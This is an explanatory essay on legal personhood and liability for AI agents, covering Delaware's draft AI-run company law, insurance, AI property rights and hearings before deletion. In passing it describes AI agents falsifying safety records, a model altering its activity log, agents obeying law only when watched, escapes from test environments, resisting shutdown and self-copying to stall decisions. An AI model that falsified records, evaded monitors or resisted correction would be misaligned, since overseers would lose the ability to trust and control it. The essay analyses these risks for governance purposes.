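A victim could sue an AI agent with no owner only if the law gave the agent some status of its own. No legal system has yet made an AI a legal person, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), and a few American states have ruled it out. But legal personhood is a set of rights and duties that legislators can grant separately, so they could give an AI some of them without making it a full legal person.

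In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the law professor Lawrence Solum treated personhood as a bundle of separate rights and duties. He asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, who manages property for another person's benefit. A trustee has to be able to hold the property, sign contracts about it and be sued for mismanaging it, but doesn't need to vote or marry. Solum considered the objection that an AI trustee couldn't repay money it lost, and answered that it could carry insurance. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) likewise describes personhood as a bundle that legislators can put together differently for different purposes.

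The contents of the bundle would make a difference to the neighbour who lost $40,000 because of the heating agent's falsified record. The table gives her likely position under four kinds of status for the agent, from the most limited to the fullest.

| What the agent has | Who pays her | Whom she can sue | Who can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duties only | The property company | The property company | The property company, or a court that orders it to |
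| A company that it runs | The agent's company, up to what it holds | The agent's company, and its owner in a few cases | The state, if it also has power over the software |
| Assets or insurance set aside for claims | The fund or insurer, up to a limit | The agent | The property company |
| Its own property and contracts | The agent | The agent | A court, since the property company could no longer delete it at will |

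### Duties without rights

The smallest change would be to give AI agents duties and no rights. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for agents that can do computer work as well as human experts. Such an agent would serve its user only within the law and would refuse an order to commit a crime. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes the central idea as making an AI agent a legal actor without making it a legal person. The law already occasionally gives duties to things that aren't legal persons. In Spain, for example, an inheritance that nobody has accepted yet can owe tax.

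Giving an agent legal duties can serve a purpose even if it owns nothing and can't pay damages. The neighbour's claim under the rule about employers failed because the agent had no such duties. If the agent had a duty not to falsify safety records, the property company would have to pay for the breach, as it would for a caretaker's. The company could still switch the agent off whenever it liked, because the agent would have no rights to prevent it.

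Legal duties would also give developers something to train for. Earlier writers often assumed that programmers would have to translate laws into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can read laws and reason about them. It is less certain that models will obey them. Hernandez Delgado warns that an agent might comply during tests and break the law when people watched it less closely. A developer could test for this by giving the agent a profitable chance to break the law in a task that seems unmonitored.

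Even an agent that passed would not have shown moral understanding, because training an agent only to obey the law also trains it to obey unjust laws.

### A company with no people in it

Delaware may soon let AI agents run companies, under a draft law that would create the "Artificial Intelligence Company". In 2022, 68% of the 500 largest American companies had their legal home in the state. Delaware announced the plan in July, and legislators could consider it when they return in January, according to WHYY News' *'Not putting brakes on'*.

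The law firm Fasken describes the draft in *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). An AI agent would manage the company, which could own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. The company would need no directors or staff, only a single member, who could be a person or another company. The member would put up the money and normally lose no more than that if the company did harm. The member could lose more by failing to keep the company adequately funded, or by using it for fraud or to break the law deliberately.

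The draft sets up a 30-month trial in which a committee of state officials would decide which companies to admit. Each company would have to hold minimum capital and tell the businesses it dealt with that it was autonomous. The member or its engineers would build limits on the company's activities into the agent, which would have to check every planned action against them and keep a detailed log. The company could go into any lawful business except banking. A single test could generally last up to 24 months, and the law would expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it.

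Something similar may already be possible. Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that the owners of an American limited liability company could sign an agreement that binds the company to whatever an algorithm decides. Lynn LoPucki warned in 2018 that algorithms could use such companies to escape regulation. Under Delaware's plan, officials would at least know which of the companies in the trial an AI was running.

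Suppose the property company becomes the member of a new company run by the heating agent. The neighbour could then sue the new company, and the draft would help her by letting a court presume certain things about what the agent knew and intended. If she won and the company held only $5,000, she would get no more than that unless she could persuade the court that the property company should have put in more money. The amount she recovers could therefore depend heavily on what "adequately funded" means.

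TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports that James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, told Delaware's governor in a letter that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. The law professor David Hoffman called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried that it would outsource liability. Another law professor, Christopher Bruner, sees no overall strategy for dealing with the harm these companies might do, and little detail about which of them the state would admit.

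Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, says the aim is to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. The draft does define this, but in most cases the liable party is a company with limited funds, which is Comer's complaint. Delaware also has a financial reason to go ahead, since company fees and taxes bring in about a third of its revenue. Fasken reports that Patibanda-Sanchez has cited income from the new companies as part of the rationale.

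Ordinary companies have more than the fear of lawsuits to restrain them. Their directors can lose their jobs and reputations or go to prison, and most directors have a conscience. Critics of the draft point out that nobody inside an AI-run company would face these restraints. The member might, but only if prosecutors could show that the member did something wrong.

The activity log is meant to make up for some of this, but an agent might alter its log, as Mythos 5 altered the record of its earlier activity in the cyber-security test. Critics of the trial cite recent escapes from test environments. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state's subcommittee on the trial, replies that those environments are like a firewall and the trial is like a fire code, and that nobody scraps the fire code when a fire gets through a wall. That is fair, but a fire code works only if inspectors can find out what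 is happening in the building. For the log to be reliable, a separate system that the agent couldn't change would have to keep it.

### Assets and insurance

Christian List compares AI systems to companies. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers had built them to function as moral agents or some arrangement transferred liability for what they did. For example, each system could have its own assets or insurance, just as most countries require cars to be insured.

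In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. *Operational Agency* recounts that experts advised the European Commission in 2019 to avoid a separate legal personality for AI and keep liability with existing persons. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) objects that electronic persons could let people avoid responsibility by shifting it to machines.

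An insurance scheme doesn't need electronic persons, since cars are insured without being persons. Electronic personhood would add a definite defendant. The neighbour could claim against the heating agent, and its insurer would pay her without first finding out whether the developer or the property company was at fault. But she would be worse off if the agent's insurance replaced her claims against the two companies and didn't cover her whole loss.

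### What happens when the owner has less to lose

Limited liability also affects how careful owners are. In a paper on this problem, Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank treats AI personhood as a way of separating the assets that victims can reach from those they can't (abstract in Solum, 2026, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*).

Suppose a machine has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, and a precaution that costs $60,000 a year would remove the danger. The precaution is worth buying, because the average harm it prevents each year is:

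0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

Whether the owner buys it depends on how much the owner could lose.

| What the owner could lose | Average loss per year | Does the precaution save the owner money? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100,000 | Yes, $40,000 a year |
| $6 million | $60,000 | It makes no difference |
| $1 million, held in a separate entity | $10,000 | No, it costs $50,000 a year more than it saves |

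An owner with $10 million at stake pays for the precaution, but not if it can use a separate entity to limit its risk to $1 million. The victims then bear the other $9 million of any accident. The owner might still buy the precaution out of decency or to protect its reputation, but the law would give it no financial reason to.

Zucca's first objection is that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so owners can split their business among many of them. Suppose the law requires $100,000 of capital for each delivery robot, and a company has 60 robots. If one entity owns them all, it holds $6 million, and the victim of any one robot can claim against all of it. If each robot has its own entity, the company still puts up $6 million, but the victim can reach only $100,000. Putting three robots in each entity would raise the victim's limit to $300,000, which still protects most of the company's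 money. The obvious remedy is to make each entity hold more capital, at least $6 million in this case.

The second objection is that many entities may run on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 entities, each with a 1% chance of an accident in any year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year and set its premiums accordingly. If they all come from one defect in the model, there may be no accidents for decades and then 1,000 at once. The average is the same, but the insurer could go bankrupt before it has paid all the victims.

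Insurance regulators often require insurers to hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. A shared failure with a 0.4% chance each year falls outside that standard, so an insurer could meet the rule without holding any capital for it. Zucca concludes that rules like this can leave almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures.

The developer is in the best position to find a shared defect, but Zucca argues that it currently bears only a small fraction of the harm. He compares it to a bank that sells its loans to investors. Regulators make such banks keep at least 5% of the risk to give them a reason to lend carefully. If the developer had to cover 5% of the $9 million that the entity in the example couldn't pay, its average loss would be $4,500 a year, so it wouldn't buy the $60,000 precaution either. If it had to cover the whole $9 million, it would buy any effective precaution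 that cost less than $90,000.

Zucca would add up liability across all the entities one owner controls, and make developers pay for defects in their models and hold capital for the purpose. The delivery company would then gain nothing by splitting up its robots. These rules would also help with Delaware's companies and the "A-corps" that Arbel and colleagues propose for AI agents. Anything an AI did in an A-corp's name would count as the A-corp's act, so the A-corp couldn't disown a sub-agent that had exceeded its instructions. But Arbel and colleagues would give an A-corp's owners limited liability unless there was evidence against doing so, and Zucca's analysis is a good reason to attach conditions to that protection.

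### Letting AI systems own and trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, would go further and let advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them. The proposal is meant to protect humans, and the argument for it doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious. It concerns systems that are about as capable as people, have different goals from ours, and could do us great harm but couldn't be sure of defeating us.

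At present, the owner of such a system may retrain or delete it, and the courts and police would support the owner. The system therefore has a reason to attack people before they stop it from pursuing its goals. People who realise this have a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with the payoffs below, where the first number is for humans and the second for the AI.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
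|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. An attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of 0 against a hostile one. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

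Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be shut down wouldn't reliably solve the problem. People couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable, and whatever the AI gained from it, people would lose. A contract not to attack would be no better, because if one side broke it and won, the other would have no court left to sue in.

Courts can enforce small contracts, though, and both sides gain from them. Suppose a seller has goods that she values at 1 and the buyer values at 6. If the price is 3, they each end up with 3. An AI might similarly design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. A payoff of 3 is tiny compared with the 5,000 from a successful attack, but an attack can happen only once and ends trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001.

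This works only for the patient. If each trade counted for just 0.1% less than the one before, then even endless trade would be worth only:

3 / (1 − 0.999) = 3,000

Attacking a peaceful opponent would again be the better choice. Salib and Goldstein don't rely on the exact numbers, and trades might become more valuable as both sides grew richer. But an AI that expects its developer to replace it next year has little reason to care about profits in ten years, so the rights might have to come with some assurance that it would still exist to use them.

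Contract rights leave some danger of conflict even when both sides are patient, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein suggest that one of the law's main functions may be to give each side a reason to expect peace from the other.

They argue that contracts would be worthless to an AI without property rights, since anybody could take what it earned. The owner's power over the AI would have to be reduced for the same reason. The AI would probably not need political rights such as the vote. Corporations already have much the same set of rights.

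An AI could use its earnings to become more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein accept this and admit that an AI powerful enough to defeat humanity with almost no effort or loss might have no reason to trade with us. They would therefore attach duties to the rights. For example, the law could forbid an AI from improving its own abilities without human oversight, or from spending money on weapons or political influence. They think rights make such duties enforceable, because a system that has property and expects to keep it can be deterred by the threat of losing it. O'Keefe and colleagues would instead train agents to want to obey the law. The two approaches are compatible, and a legislature that doubted the training would have reason to want fines as well.

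Researchers could test part of this argument by giving agents accounts in a simulated market. Some agents would keep their earnings and pay fines for breaking the rules, while others would be subject to the same rules but own nothing. If the first group broke fewer rules, even when detection was unlikely, that would be some evidence that property gives an AI a reason to behave. It would be weaker evidence about a much more capable system deciding whether to attack. Before anyone could open a real account for an AI system, the law would have to specify which part of the system owned it.

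### Companies as a precedent

Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) argue in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. The usual reply is that companies have rights even though they have no experiences. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that legal rights require consciousness. The law has given rights to companies, foundations and states because doing so was useful.

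But the usefulness of company rights depends partly on the people in companies. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that responsibility in a company always leads back to identifiable humans, and that the most important feature of personhood is that others can enforce consequences for broken obligations. A judge can deter other directors by sending one to prison for fraud, but fining an AI-run company that had already spent its money might deter nobody. Delaware's single member keeps one human or company attached, but that member has much less to lose than the directors of an ordinary firm.

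Limited liability also has a mixed record in companies. *From Slaves to Synths?* points out that owners can already take risks at other people's expense, and that courts sometimes have to disregard a company's separate status when someone has used it for fraud. Giving AI similar protection would add to the problem. The paper also argues that AI can take part in commerce without being a legal person, which is true of most current uses. For instance, the accounting firm's agents paid invoices in the firm's name.

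The comparison with companies supports some parts of legal personhood better than others. It is hard to see who would lose if an AI system had a registered name and insurance that victims could claim on, as long as they could still sue the people behind it. Limited liability for owners and letting an AI build up wealth that no person controls each need a separate defence.

### What an accountable machine would be owed

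Suppose a regulator concludes that the heating agent falsified the record and plans to delete the agent. A human caretaker who had done the same could have demanded a hearing before losing his licence. Whether the agent should get a hearing may depend on whether it can be wronged.

In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) work out what the law would owe an AI that could be wronged. They distinguish companies, which the state creates and can dissolve, from natural persons, whose fundamental rights the state must recognise. They think a future AI might qualify as a natural person if it could reason, govern itself, persist over time and keep its promises, and perhaps only if it could also feel. They don't think current language models qualify, and they don't recommend building systems that would.

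Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and others have argued that rights for AI would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon answer that if engineers save a system's weights and current state, they can restart it later, so switching it off takes away its liberty but doesn't destroy it. The law already restricts people's liberty to protect the public, for example through quarantine. Alexander and Simon would let a specialised monitoring system suspend an AI person as soon as it showed signs of danger. A board would then review the case, and a representative would speak for the suspended AI. The board would have to give reasons, the AI could appeal, and the government would have to justify the suspension again at regular intervals.

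They think this could also make AI systems less likely to resist being switched off, since a system that trusted the guarantee would have less to lose. Salib and Goldstein doubt that such promises are credible, but storing a system costs much less than running it, so people have less reason to break a promise to store it than a promise to keep it running. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. The guarantee would still mean little to a system that cared about finishing something by a deadline, or that expected the board to retrain it before restarting it.

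If the heating agent can do wrong but isn't a moral patient, as Semler thinks is possible, deleting it without a hearing wouldn't wrong it. The regulator would still have reasons to hold one. The log might be mistaken, or another program might have changed the tenant's record. Deleting the wrong agent would leave the real fault in place, and the property company would lose a system it had paid for. Companies get hearings for similar reasons, since people suffer when a court wrongly fines their company.

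American courts decide how much procedure the government owes somebody by weighing the interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how much that risk would fall with more safeguards, and the government's interest. If an agent isn't a moral patient, the interest at stake would belong to the property company and its tenants. A short hearing might be enough when the log is clear, but the agent would need a fuller one when the log conflicts with other records.

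If the regulator holds the agent answerable, in Shoemaker's sense, it should also listen to the agent's explanation and compare it with the other evidence. Reasons for the decision would be useful too, mainly to the property company and to developers who want to avoid the same fault. The agent could use them only if it were going to run again.

A machine that isn't a moral patient would have no claim of its own against deletion. The regulator should still usually wait, because investigators may want to restart the agent from its saved state and see whether it falsifies the record again. The neighbour might also need that evidence for her lawsuit. Once both had finished with the agent, deleting it would be no worse than destroying an old file.

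If nobody could tell whether the agent was a moral patient, the regulator could keep it in storage instead. Storing one agent would take few resources, but agents can copy themselves. In *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel discusses AI persons that could divide and merge at will, which he calls "fission-fusion monsters". If every copy could demand its own hearing and storage, an agent could delay a decision by making a million copies of itself beforehand. The regulator could avoid this by holding one hearing for all the copies that shared the same history up to the falsified record, and storing that history once.
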